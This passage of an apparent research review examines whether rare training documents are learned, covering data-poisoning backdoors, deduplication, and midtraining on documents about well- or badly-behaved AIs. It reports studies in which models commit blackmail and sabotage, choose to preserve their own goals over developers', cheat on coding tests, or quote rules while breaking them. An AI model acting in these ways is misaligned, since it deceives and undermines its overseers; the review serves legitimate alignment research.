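Now suppose that the gibberish rule takes 100 bits and lowers the loss on the planted documents by 2 per token. At their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data, the gain per bit is

0.0000016 × 2 / 100 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁸

The rule is worth eight times as much per bit, even though its share is about 125,000 times smaller. The 100 bits and both reductions in loss are guesses, so the calculation shows only that a tiny share is compatible with the knapsack argument.

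Gu and colleagues' results on simple procedures support this explanation, because a small model learned a general rule that made up a far smaller share of its training data than the biographies it ignored. The evidence from refusals is less direct. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the update from a single general refusal mostly pointed in the same directions as the average update from 256 safety examples, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, so different refusals seem to teach a model much the same thing. A direct test would make the behaviour more complicated while keeping the trigger and the number of documents fixed. Souly and colleagues list the effect of complexity as an open question.

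Hu and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly by giving models of three sizes the same data. The larger models showed the backdoor far more often, though part of this difference may come from their greater skill at running commands. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that larger models learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. The larger Hubble models likewise memorized passages from fewer copies. This greater sensitivity may have helped to offset the larger amounts of clean data in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. But model size can't explain why the number of poisoned examples also decided the outcome in their fine-tuning experiments, where they increased the data a hundredfold without changing the model.

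## Whether rare demonstrations of safe conduct are learned

A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, so a model can learn a behaviour that is very rare in its training data. Good conduct may be harder to learn this way, because it has no trigger and has to extend to situations that no document describes. The worry that developers might remove it by accident rests on three claims:

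1. Few training documents show an AI system behaving well in a difficult situation.
2. Deduplication and limits on memorization weaken the influence of rare documents.
3. If the influence of these documents is too weak, the model doesn't learn the conduct they show.

If all three hold, deduplicating a corpus to protect Mara Quill's phone number may also prevent the model from learning the rule about passwords.

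### How scarce good examples are

AI is not a rare subject on the web. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to find text about AI systems and about menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data. A model trained on the full data chose the worse of two actions in 45 per cent of test scenarios about AI conduct, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without the flagged text. On balance, web text about AI seems to push models towards bad conduct. This fits the claim that examples of good AI conduct are scarce, although nobody counted them. Stories about honest people are far more common, and a model may learn from those too.

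### What deduplication removes

Ordinary deduplication filters remove copies of a text but keep different texts that express the same value. Suppose a corpus of 300 billion tokens contains 100 documents about stray passwords, and deduplication shrinks the corpus to 207 billion tokens, as it did with the Pile. If the documents are 100 different stories, all of them survive and their exposure share rises by 45 per cent. If 61 of them are copies of one story, one document survives for each of the 40 distinct stories, and the share falls by 42 per cent.

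Deduplication weakens demonstrations that exist mainly as copies, such as a widely reposted code of conduct, and slightly strengthens those that occur once. Developers can also upsample good documents after deduplicating. Only filters that match documents by meaning could remove some of the 40 stories.

Limits on memorization, such as differential privacy, are more likely to prevent a model from learning from a demonstration that occurs once than from one that is repeated. This matters less if the model can infer the right conduct from other text, but Feldman's long-tail theorem does not establish whether it can.

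### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained models with and without duplicates and then compared how safely they behave. The nearest test concerns rare diseases. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examines synthetic medical text in which long, complex patient records produced the most redundant items, leaving less weight for brief notes and unusual cases. Deduplicating this text improved the overall performance of a model trained on it. On two benchmarks, however, the effect on rare cases was small, unstable and statistically indistinguishable from the effect on common cases, although rare cases would be expected to benefit most. This gives no sign that deduplication makes rare material harder to learn, but the result may not apply to safe conduct, which is a different task from recognizing a disease.

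The Pythia models would allow a direct test that takes little compute, because they come in two versions, one trained on the original Pile and the other on the deduplicated Pile. Researchers could give both versions the same safety training and compare the results. But they would learn little about demonstrations by AI assistants, because the Pile dates from 2020 and contains few such demonstrations.

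Developers do deduplicate datasets made specifically for safety. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained models that label prompts and answers as safe or harmful in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. Synthetic datasets of this kind often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands, so a model could learn to judge the phrasing instead of the content. To find such examples, they used a simple classifier that considers which words a text contains but not their order. They deleted the examples it labelled confidently, which reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language.

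This method targets repeated patterns that an exact-match filter would miss. It also tends to keep unusual examples, since a word-based classifier is less likely to be confident about them. But it could delete a good example just because it is easy to classify. Tasawong and colleagues' comparisons with other safety classifiers don't isolate this step's contribution.

### Teaching conduct with one per cent of the data

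In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios in which an AI system has to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. In one scenario, an AI building its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or preserve the AI's own.

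For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers had language models write stories, news articles, lecture transcripts and other documents about AIs facing similar choices. On average, about 2,815 documents per scenario showed an AI choosing well, and a similar number showed one choosing badly. Each set made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens when it was added. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

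| Training data | Scenarios used to write documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent means that the model did more than store answers to particular scenarios. The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

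These demonstrations made up a small share of training exposures but were not rare by count. The token totals imply that each document appeared about once, while each scenario appeared thousands of times in different wording. A developer can therefore teach such choices with a small part of the corpus, but the experiment doesn't show that ten documents would be enough. It also tested the model only with multiple-choice questions.

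OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

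On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models. In most chat tests, the copies with good and bad examples did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

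OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped mainly by making the subject of AI conduct more prominent to the model, which would explain why bad examples helped too. In that case, the number of demonstrations partly measures how often the subject comes up. The company also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### One pass over a safety corpus

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether repeating safety text adds anything. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which had already trained on 49 billion tokens, for another 500 million tokens on one of six kinds of text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

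All six models then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. They next went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs rewarded helpfulness, and as a side effect the models refused fewer harmful requests. Before DPO, the model trained on ordinary web text and the one trained on safety text had about the same refusal rate. During DPO, the rate fell by 32 percentage points for the web-text model and 24 for the safety-text model.

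The safety corpus had only 219 million different tokens, so the model had made 2.3 passes over it. The researchers trained another model on a single pass. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell.

| Test | Web text | Safety text, 2.3 passes | Safety text, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| BeaverTails | 35.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| XSTest | 51.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

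One pass gave 85 per cent of the benefit on AdvBench and all of it on XSTest, so repeating the same documents added little. This suggests that removing exact copies from such a corpus would do little harm. BeaverTails is weaker evidence because many of its prompts also appear in the safety text. A single pass contained 219 million tokens of varied material, so the results don't show what would happen with a corpus containing only a few demonstrations.

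The placement of the safety text mattered more than its repetition. Models lost 51 points on XSTest when they trained on the safety text and then on 500 million tokens of web text, but 35 when the order was reversed. The safety text also helped less when it made up a smaller share of training. Overall, it preserved about 9 points of refusal when it followed 49 billion tokens of training, 3 points when it followed 504 billion, and half a point when it followed 4 trillion. The number of safety tokens was the same each time, so this resembles the dilution of inserted passages in the Hubble models. Longer prior training may also have made the models harder to change.

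The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful its answers were. The model had retained a tendency to refuse without clearly becoming better at judging harm. Lu and colleagues found the same protective effect in a Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile, but they did not test its counterpart trained on the original Pile.

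### Safety judgements throughout pretraining

Other researchers have made safety judgements very common in the training data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split educational web text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a verdict after each, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. After each unsafe verdict, they added an end-of-text marker to teach the model to stop. Over 100 billion tokens, this comes to hundreds of millions of verdicts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this data, with matching verdicts in post-training, resisted attacks on its safeguards better than an ordinary model did.

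They also tested whether a model can learn harmful behaviour from safe text, using a small artificial world in which they decided which drugs caused which effects. Text could safely explain what a drug does, even if the effect was dangerous, but text that started from a dangerous effect and named a drug to cause it counted as harmful. They removed all the harmful text from pretraining. Attackers who wrote the first words of the model's answer still got it to name a suitable drug 31 per cent of the time, and attacks succeeded 43 per cent of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

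The model had trained on statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" and on safe examples that went from an effect back to a drug, and it could evidently combine the two. A model can therefore learn from related examples a behaviour that never appears in its training data. Removing every mention of dangerous effects made nearly all attacks fail, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. With the regular verdicts, attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 2 per cent after it, and accuracy was 75 per cent.

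In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted longer judgements into about a tenth of their documents. In each judgement, an AI persona guided by a written constitution commented in the first person on the preceding text. The judgements averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55 per cent to the training data.

The researchers then compared two models with 3 billion parameters that trained on the same comments, one throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining and the other only in the final stage. The model with early exposure followed the constitution better and chose the safe option more often in moral dilemmas that were unlike its training data, with a lead of 19 percentage points on the dilemmas. Early exposure had given a smaller model, trained on 100 billion tokens, a lead of only about 4 points. Late exposure was enough to make the model resist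 attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

This partly conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding their documents only in midtraining gave most of the benefit. The two studies used different kinds of text and tests, so the best timing may depend on what a developer wants the model to learn. Minder and colleagues also found that the gains shrank when post-training didn't match the persona from pretraining.

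More safety data does not always make a model safer. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used text rated safe and added refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, starting at the beginning of training, after 20 per cent, after 60 per cent, or never. Before post-training, and with ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, although they had trained on less of the added material than the model that started at the beginning. The model that trained only on text rated safe was the least safe.

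### How 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens

The evidence that casts the most doubt on whether rare demonstrations of safe conduct are learned comes from *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026). It uses an invented harbour where an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to jobs. A charter sets out who should get each job without mentioning price, whereas a profit-maximizing dispatcher would pick the cheapest crew.

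Researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit meant choosing the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with decisions that broke the charter to save money, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The reverse experiment produced a smaller change, with a model midtrained to maximize profit going from choosing the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time to 46 per cent.

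The 2 per cent figure makes the model look more fragile than it was. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. A dispatcher that always chose the cheapest crew would get every example right, while one that followed the charter would get 164 wrong. The experiment therefore shows that direct examples of conduct can outweigh a far larger volume of documents about it, but not that 164 bad examples would override thousands of clear good ones. In a further test, where a tenth of the examples favoured the charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest fitted both, most of the effect of midtraining still disappeared.

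This matters for rare demonstrations because much of a model's later training is probably ambiguous in the same way. An assistant that completes ordinary coding tasks rarely has to choose between using a stray password and reporting honestly. If a few tasks reward such shortcuts, they may be the only ones that favor one behavior over the other.

### Rules that no one demonstrated

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules missing from fine-tuning. This time every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but only five of the charter's seven clauses ever decided the outcome. Models learned those five even without midtraining on the charter. For the other two, midtraining raised rule-following from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

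The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses without worked examples. In a related experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the researchers removed worked examples of every clause and fine-tuned the model on the ambiguous decisions. The model followed the charter in 22 per cent of conflicts without charter documents, 37 per cent with descriptions alone, and 65 per cent with both descriptions and examples.

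Lu and colleagues found something similar with refusals. One of their six kinds of text consisted of published rules for AI systems, discussions of alignment and surveys of human values. This text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Both results suggest that a document stating the rule about passwords is much less effective than a story in which an assistant follows it.

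Fine-tuning can even weaken rules that its examples leave out. In a second invented setting, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about Python 4, a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied four of these rules in 75 per cent of the problems that called for them. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, mostly programs that used only the other four rules, the rate fell to 50 per cent. The programs may have taught the model that the missing rules were optional.

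These settings are a harder test than real moral conduct in one respect. One of the missing charter clauses breaks ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter. Nothing else in the charter implies this rule, whereas ordinary texts about honesty offer clues about how to handle a stray password. Most of the results come from single training runs, and the post-training was much simpler than a commercial developer's.

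In May 2026, Anthropic reported midtraining a model on 41 million tokens of documents that explain the rules a model should follow, then fine-tuning it on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of aligned behaviour. For every number of examples tested, the midtrained model behaved better in unfamiliar agent tests than one that was only fine-tuned. The documents and the examples supported the same conduct.

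### Examples that include reasons

The number of demonstrations may matter less than what they contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 not to commit blackmail, sabotage and similar acts in fictional tests. Before this training, it committed such acts 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, 30 million tokens in all, reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with 85 million tokens of such examples, to about 1 per cent.

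A different dataset achieved the same with 3 million tokens, 28 times fewer than the dataset that closely imitated the tests. Its conversations are much less like the tests: a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. In the last step of preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution for the model, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

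Refusals show a similar pattern. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain only a refusal to examples that contain only an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, and the harmless requests in it are ones that only sound dangerous.

| Safety examples | Content of each answer | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
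|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Refusal | 3% | 48% |
| 256 | Reasons | 2% | 71% |
| 1,024 | Refusal | 1% | 24% |
| 1,024 | Reasons | 3% | 71% |

A few hundred examples were enough for the model to turn down nearly all the harmful requests. Adding more refusals without reasons mostly taught it to turn down harmless requests too, while adding more refusals with reasons changed little.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the charter-trained model was only 8 points more likely to follow the charter than a model without that midtraining after reinforcement learning on ambiguous decisions,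 compared with 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning. The results probably differed because Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents taught, whereas the dispatcher's rewards were consistent with either motive.

### Reciting, endorsing and acting on a rule

A model may be able to recite a rule against using passwords it finds, say that it agrees with the rule, and still break it. Recall, stated agreement and behavior therefore need separate tests. A completion test shows whether the model has stored the wording, and an interview shows what it says about the rule. To see whether the model follows the rule, researchers have to give it a task in which it comes across a password and could gain by using it.

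Baines and colleagues found a wide gap between what the models said and what they did. The model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time knew its clauses about equally well, and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. An interview would therefore not have distinguished a model that had learned the conduct from one that had lost it. After reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned in writing before each decision sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

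Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and conduct. Among their experimental models, those that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and committed blackmail less often. But the models had trained on different numbers of constitution documents, and training on more documents could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so they had learned what Claude is supposed to believe more fully than they had adopted those beliefs. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model whose safety training drew on this research.
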